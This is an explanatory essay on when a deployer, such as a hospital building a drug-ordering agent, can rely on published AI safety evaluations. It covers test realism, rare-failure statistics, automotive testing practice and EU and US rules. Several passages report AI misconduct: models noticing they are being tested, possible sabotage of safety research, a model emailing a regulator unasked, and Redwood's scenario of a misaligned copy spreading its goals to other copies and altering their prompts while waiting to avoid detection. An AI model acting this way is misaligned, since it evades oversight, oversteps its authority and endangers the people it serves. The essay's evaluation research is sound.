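The simulation resembled real use on all three measures. The traditional tests were easy to recognise, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The 26.8 per cent figure also comes almost entirely from one large test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, in which the model mentioned being tested 43.7 per cent of the time. In eight of the 15 tests for scheming, the model never mentioned being tested.

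Replaying old conversations can't show what a model would do in a situation that has not yet arisen, such as a chance to sabotage research inside an AI company, so evaluators have to invent those situations. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes finding out whether a model will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's attempt to make such tests realistic. The researchers started from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program, in which one model simulates the user and the tool results for the model under test. Petri's scenarios often contained suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so they studied the requests Claude Code sends and gave the tested model a similar system prompt and tools.

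Souly and colleagues then tested whether models were recognising the simulated environment or the task. They summarised real tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code and ran those tasks in the simulated environment. Most models could not tell the results from real sessions, and the best was right only 62 per cent of the time. But when the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, models could still identify the test, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because a model given a similar task in real use might also suspect a test and so behave the same way.

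The institute found no confirmed sabotage by the four models it tested. This is reassuring about those scenarios, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when very confident that nobody would notice.

A more realistic test can change the results in either direction. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri's auditing model draft several versions of each step, while a copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most lifelike. They then asked each tested model whether a Petri transcript or a real one looked more real. The models chose the ordinary Petri transcript in 1 to 14 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and the improved one in 6 to 26 per cent, so the improved audits were still easy to recognise.

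In these lifelike audits, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour had been drastic action that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human, and the lifelike audits never combined those conditions. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm more often when the harm was hidden in routine work. Lower awareness of being tested can't fully explain these changes, because the lifelike audits also contained different situations.

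### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one instance. If an evaluation finds no failures in *n* independent samples, it shows only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence.

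Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful reply, even when no such reply has appeared. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts usually rises with the size of the set, and they found that it rises in a regular way. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*.

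For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has halved from 6 to 3 as *n* grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 1.5 at 10,000 prompts and 0.75 at 100,000, or probabilities of about 3 and 18 per cent. A larger deployment of a model that looked safe on 1,000 prompts could therefore include at least one prompt that often elicits the behaviour.

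Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest prompts in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. For most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. With only ten prompts behind each line, an unlucky test set could also distort the forecast.

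Estimating how likely a model is to give any harmful reply normally requires many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent.

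To reduce the computation needed, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal state so that it misbehaved more often, sampled replies from this unsafe copy, and corrected for the change. A harmful reply *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*u*(*x*) instead of 1, where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it and *u*(*x*) is the probability that the copy would.

Suppose the original model writes a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the copy writes it half the time. Each harmful reply from the copy is then given a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the original's true rate. With 500 samples from the original, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful reply at all. In practice, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer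 samples than ordinary testing. Their method requires access to the weights and a reliable judge of harm.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving one rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the same request is worded differently.

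In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by using a copy of the model with changed weights. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95 per cent of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The events in that test were appearances of particular tokens, whose true probabilities the researchers could check, and the largest model in the study had 2.6 billion parameters. The method estimates the risk for one fixed prompt, so forecasting the risk for a whole service would also require knowing which prompts people will send.

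### New uses and misalignment that spreads

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and deployment simulation depends on a similar assumption. This assumption can fail because people may give a more capable model tasks they never gave the old one, and because attackers adapt to the model they face. Reweighting a sample can't recover the failure rate for a situation that is missing from it. For example, if the hospital replayed a year of chat transcripts, it might find no requests to change a drug order, because the chat model couldn't do that.

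The formula also assumes that one failure has no effect on the next. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this may stop being true for agents that share code, files or memory. One copy of a model might adopt a harmful goal during an unusually ambitious task and leave text that leads other copies to adopt it. A copy with enough access might alter other copies' system prompts or the servers that run them. Tests of separate copies before release could miss this, since the goal might first appear in real use.

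Such spreading could multiply the measured failure rate. Suppose separate copies fail once in 100,000 tasks, and each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures. Each original failure then leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 failures in total, so the overall rate is twice the measured rate. If each failure causes an average of 0.9 more, the overall rate is ten times the measured rate. If each causes an average of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and failures continue until someone intervenes or the system runs out of copies to affect.

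Redwood Research's main real example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The episode shows a strange trait spreading, but not a model deliberately recruiting other copies. Redwood thought deliberate spreading was quite unlikely for models at the time, because they were poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they did. It expects that protection to weaken as models improve.

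If nothing like this happened in a developer's earlier deployments, Redwood regards that as reasonable evidence that it won't happen in a similar one, but as weaker evidence if the new model is more capable or has more access. Redwood also cautions against assuming that early attempts would be clumsy and easy to catch, because a misaligned copy might wait for a good opportunity, and a later attempt could succeed even if some earlier ones were caught. Redwood says that only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos had discussed the problem, and that the report left it out of the overall assessment. It recommends that developers treat spreading between copies as a separate risk and keep auditing models while they are in use.

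## Which results can a deployer inherit, and what must be tested again?

A deployer can inherit a published result if none of the deployer's changes affects an assumption behind it. Few results about a language model's behaviour meet this condition once the model is compressed and given tools, but the deployer can often re-establish a result by repeating part of the original test. Car makers have long organised their testing this way because they also test software before the vehicle exists.

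### Four stages of testing in cars

Engineers who write control software for cars often start with a diagram of connected blocks that a computer can simulate. Rapita Systems' *Model-based software testing* describes four stages of testing. In model-in-the-loop testing, engineers simulate the diagram on an ordinary computer before any code exists. In software-in-the-loop testing, they generate code from the diagram, compile it and run it there too. In processor-in-the-loop testing, they run the code on the type of processor that the car will use, and in hardware-in-the-loop testing, they run it on the real control hardware.

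In back-to-back testing, the engineers run the same tests at different stages and compare the outputs. According to MathWorks' *PIL Testing in ISO 26262 Projects*, passing the same tests against the same expected values shows that the diagram and the processor's code are numerically equivalent, but the tests show this only for the inputs they include. Using one set of expected values throughout also stops small losses from building up unnoticed, as they did when the hospital's engineers compared each version only with the one before.

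One of the riskier steps, which resembles quantization, is converting the diagram's decimal values to scaled whole numbers in the code. For example, the diagram may use a speed of 27.3, while the code stores 273 and a scale of 0.1. PikeTec's *Model-in-Loop Testing with TPT* describes this scaling as particularly error-prone, so PikeTec's software compares each value separately and lets engineers set a tolerance. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has four levels of strictness, from A to D. MathWorks and PikeTec both sell tools for back-to-back testing. MathWorks describes this testing as "highly recommended" at levels C and D, whereas PikeTec claims that the standard requires it.

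Rounding alone can change most of a language model's replies, so an engineer who required them to match word for word would reject almost every configuration. The hospital has to compare rates instead, which takes many more test cases than comparing two numbers.

### Components made for an unknown car

A company that makes a braking chip may not know which car will contain it. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that this caused problems for component makers under ISO 26262, and that many were at first highly critical of the standard's solution, the "safety element out of context". The maker develops such a component for an assumed vehicle and writes down the assumptions.

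Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the component maker has to supply. Assumptions of use cover what the finished vehicle must provide, such as response times and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the car. Assumptions of environment cover interfaces, electrical characteristics and limits on integration. The component maker tests the component under these assumptions and writes a safety manual with instructions for the car maker on how to integrate, configure and test the component.

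For example, the chip maker might assume that another part of the car will cut the power within 10 milliseconds of a fault signal. If the car maker's design takes 50 milliseconds, the chip's test results are still correct, but they no longer show that the brakes are safe. The car maker can find the problem by checking one number, without repeating the chip maker's tests.

The arrangement depends on every company in the chain passing on its assumptions. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), an early paper on applying the idea, describes the difficulty of dividing safety work among chip makers, parts suppliers and car makers. AI has a similar chain, from developer to host to deployer, but a typical published evaluation has no safety manual. It gives a refusal rate and perhaps some settings, so the deployer has to work out which settings must stay the same for the result to hold.

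### MLTE

*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) proposed a staged testing process for machine-learning engineers called Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, or MLTE (pronounced "melt"). The process is meant to prevent failures at the boundary between a model and the rest of a system, such as when a model is accurate enough but too slow for the product.

MLTE has two phases, Internal Model Testing and System Dependent Model Testing. Before the first phase, the model's developers and its future users agree on a measure of accuracy and a baseline. The developers then improve the model until it beats the baseline. Before the second phase, the two groups also agree on what the surrounding system needs, such as robustness, fairness or low running costs. The developers then collect evidence that the model meets each requirement.

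A requirement starts as an abstract property, such as "replies quickly". The developers choose a measurement, for example the response times for 1,000 requests on the hospital's chips. They write a validator, a small program that accepts or rejects the result, perhaps by checking that 95 per cent of replies took less than three seconds. MLTE's software stores the requirements and results and combines them in a report.

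Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE empirically in 2023. It has since become an open-source tool with a catalogue of example tests. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) adds a way to derive tests from descriptions of situations the system will face, and reports very positive feedback from its use in practice.

In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) examined which qualities a team can test on the machine-learning component alone. They collected 163 qualities from international standards and earlier studies and merged them into 80 groups. They judged that a team could test 44 of the groups on the component alone and 10 only on the complete system. For example, testing co-existence, the ability to share computing resources without disrupting other programs, requires the complete system.

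Of the 44 groups that a team can test on the component, 40 also depend on requirements from the surrounding system. For example, a laboratory can measure response time but can't decide whether three seconds is acceptable in a pharmacy. For such qualities, the hospital can at most inherit the measurement and must set its own pass mark.

The evidence that MLTE prevents failures is still thin. The four people who sorted the qualities agreed only moderately at first (Fleiss' kappa was 0.54) and settled their differences by discussion. Lewis and colleagues also surveyed 22 practitioners, who supported the list, but their support doesn't show that teams using it find more faults. When asked what they test, the practitioners mentioned predictive quality, mainly accuracy, most often. It accounted for only about 19 per cent of the answers, although Lewis and colleagues call this an "overwhelming dominance".

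MLTE ends with a report on the model, whereas *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and McCarthy, 2023) divides testing into tests of the model alone, the integrated system and the system in operation. The hospital needs all three, but it can't negotiate requirements with a laboratory that published its model months ago, so it has to start from the published results and work out what they assume.

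### One model with three changes

Suppose the laboratory tested its model with 16-bit weights, an empty system prompt and no tools. The hospital runs it with 4-bit weights, a system prompt about clinical work and two tools, one that searches patient records and one that drafts drug orders. The table lists some results that the laboratory might have published.

| Published result | What it assumes | Changes that affect the assumption | Cheapest useful test |
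|---|---|---|---|
| The training data contained no patient records | The developer's account is accurate | None | None |
| The written specification has no conflicting rules | The model receives no other rules | System prompt | Read the prompt and the specification together, using hard cases |
| The model can solve a set of dosing problems | The skill survives in the new configuration | Mainly 4-bit weights | Repeat some of the solved problems |
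| The model could not plan a way to hide an overdose | Nothing supplies the missing skill or facts | Mainly the tools | Repeat the failed task with the tools |
| 85 per cent correct on a medical exam | Same number format and instructions | 4-bit weights, system prompt | Give both versions the same questions |
| 98 per cent of harmful requests refused | Same number format and instructions, text replies only | All three | Send both versions the same requests and score tool calls too |
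| No personal data leaked in 3,000 chats | The model has no access to private data | Records tool | Limit in software what the tool can return, and test that limit |
| About 3 failures per 100,000 real requests | Same users and same configuration | All three | None before release; monitor |

The hospital can inherit only the first result without retesting, because it concerns the past and nothing the hospital does can change it. The two capability results need little retesting. A few repeated successes would confirm the dosing result. The overdose result was a failure, so a new test with the tools could overturn it but could never fully confirm it.

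The refusal test takes the most work, because compression, instructions and tools can each change how a model responds to harmful requests. The test tools should record each call without carrying it out, so the agent can't change a real order. The engineers should also send harmless requests from staff, to catch a version that refuses too much.

Testing the finished agent first takes the least work. If its refusal rate is close enough to the rate the laboratory measured, the hospital doesn't need to know what each change did. If the rate has dropped, the engineers can restore the 16-bit weights, the empty prompt and the tool-free set-up one at a time, which takes three more runs. These runs may not clearly identify the cause if two changes lower the rate only in combination.

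### How many requests are enough

The hospital's safety officer wants to show that the refusal rate hasn't fallen by more than two percentage points. Finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show this. If the laboratory's version refuses 95 of 100 requests and the hospital's refuses 90 of another 100, the difference is not statistically significant, but the true drop could easily be five points or more.

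An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the rate has fallen by the full margin and passes the new version only if the data make that unlikely. (Statisticians call it a non-inferiority test when only a fall matters.) Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true refusal rates, *m* the margin and *d* the true fall. The number of requests needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*m* − *d*)²

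With the value 1.645, a version that has really lost two points has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The value 0.842 gives an acceptable version an 80 per cent chance of passing. If both rates are 95 per cent, *n* is 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.02², or about 1,470. The hospital's version then passes only if it refuses no more than about ten fewer requests than the laboratory's version.

| Situation | Requests per version |
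|---|---|
| Both rates 95%, rule out a fall of 2 points | 1,470 |
| Both rates 95%, rule out a fall or a rise of 2 points | 2,030 |
| Rate has really fallen from 95% to 94%, rule out a fall of 2 points | 6,420 |
| Both rates 98%, rule out a fall of 2 points | 610 |
| Both rates 95%, same requests for both versions, verdicts differ on 4% | 620 |

At the laboratory's rate of 98 per cent, its 1,000 requests are therefore enough, and an unchanged version would pass about 94 per cent of the time. If the rate had really fallen by one point, the margin would be halved to one point, and the test would need roughly four times as many requests for the same chance of passing.

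A paired test, which sends the same requests to both versions, usually needs fewer requests. Two separate sets may differ by chance in how many borderline requests they contain, and the test has to be large enough to allow for that. In a paired test, a request that both versions refuse adds nothing to the difference, so only the requests with different verdicts add noise. The 0.095 in the calculation is the share of verdicts that would differ if the two versions' verdicts were unrelated. If they differ on only 4 per cent of requests, 0.04 replaces 0.095 and *n* falls to about 620.

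That share varies from model to model (Kaya found 3 to 10 per cent even for 8-bit copies), so the officer should estimate it in a small trial before deciding how large the test must be. Asking the same 50 questions many times can't replace asking 620 different ones, because the result would depend too much on those 50. For some benchmark data, NIST, the American standards institute, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

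For failures that should never happen, the officer can use the 3/*n* rule, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failures. If each trial fails with probability *r*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*, which equals 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. If the agent handles 1,500 test orders without making an unapproved change, the true rate could still be 0.2 per cent, or about four unapproved changes a week at 300 orders a day. A program that blocks every unapproved order gives much better protection than a larger test.

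### Who has to test under EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as the laboratory's, from AI systems, such as the hospital's agent. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

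That chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Its chairs say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. It mainly addresses large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, rather than errors such as a wrong dose for one patient.

Within those limits, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to match the model's expected use in their evaluations, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools, even though the chapter covers models and "not AI systems". Developers must consider the integrations they plan and those they know of for similar models. A developer that doesn't know of the hospital's agent doesn't have to test anything like it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous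 Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared the published practice of eight developers with this requirement. It found some adjustments to computing budgets, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests.

Each signatory must also write a Model Report, which contains much of what a car maker would find in a safety manual. The report must state how the developer assumes others will integrate the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if extra tools, more computing power or new integrations seriously weaken that argument. However, the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. The developer publishes only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the hospital may never see the assumptions it ought to check.

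The Code lets a developer skip some steps, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed. The new model must present no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The European Commission's text includes affordances, such as access to tools, among those differences, but the version on the Future of Life Institute's site does not.

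The benchmark condition tests for gains in capability, so it is a poor check on compression. A 4-bit copy that scored slightly lower and refused half as often would meet the condition. The rule against known differences should exclude that copy, but only if someone has measured how often it refuses.

Duties for AI systems depend on what the systems do. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment among the duties for high-risk systems. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 with amendments known as the AI Omnibus. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

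The National Law Review warns against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office gained a larger enforcement role. Software that drafts drug orders may well count as a medical device, in which case the hospital's agent would have until August 2028 to comply. Until then, the Act requires more evidence about the most advanced models than about the high-risk systems built with them, although other medical device rules may still apply.

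### American guidance

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes part of it. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmark tests of language models. The international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES, covers similar topics in its July guidance, but leaves out refusal tests, other tests of safeguards, methods specific to agents, and how to interpret results. The hospital therefore has to look elsewhere for guidance on the tests it needs most. For agents, the network refers readers to the NIST draft and an example protocol by METR.

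In August 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft that is closer to the hospital's problem, a method for organisations that want to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the method, called TEVV-Athlon, as having four stages. An organisation starts from its own objectives and puts the system through a series of "events". The method covers agents as well as models alone.

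### Too many configurations to test

The main objection to repeating tests is that configurations multiply faster than anyone can test them. Suppose a model's customers use four number formats, three inference engines, five types of chip and ten system prompts, and can switch each of five tools on or off. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 10 × 2⁵ = 19,200 configurations. At 1,470 requests per configuration, the laboratory would need about 28 million replies to measure the refusal rate in every one.

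This is a good argument against making the laboratory test everything, but a weak one against testing by deployers. The hospital runs only one or a few configurations, and a paired test of 620 requests needs about 1,240 replies. Its testing burden comes mainly from updates, since a new prompt or engine version can change the result.

The laboratory can also test by class of change, starting from its reference configuration and changing one component at a time. In this example, that leaves only 23 alternatives to test. A customer could then see that a certain 4-bit format lowers refusals by half a point and that a new chip causes no measurable drop. Car engineers use a related method when they argue that a part is proven in use, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) includes a change analysis in its example of such an argument. But testing changes one at a time can't show how they interact. A system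 prompt might work well at 16 bits and fail at 4, so someone still has to test the final combination.

Another reply is to release the system and monitor it. Lewis and colleagues define a machine-learning system to include a monitoring component that raises an alert when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Monitoring works well for frequent faults such as slow replies or failed tool calls, but it is much slower for refusals because harmful requests are rarer. If the hospital receives 2,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 620 harmful requests will take 310 days, and any that the agent carries out in that time may hurt someone.

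Publishing the tested configuration takes the laboratory little effort and saves every customer some work. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) proposes "evaluation cards" that record the reasons for a test's design and its known problems and limits. If the laboratory also released its verdict on each of the 1,000 requests, the hospital could run a paired test without running the 16-bit model, provided it used the same judge. The laboratory might not want to publish a list of the harmful requests that worked, but it could share the list with customers who agree to keep it confidential.
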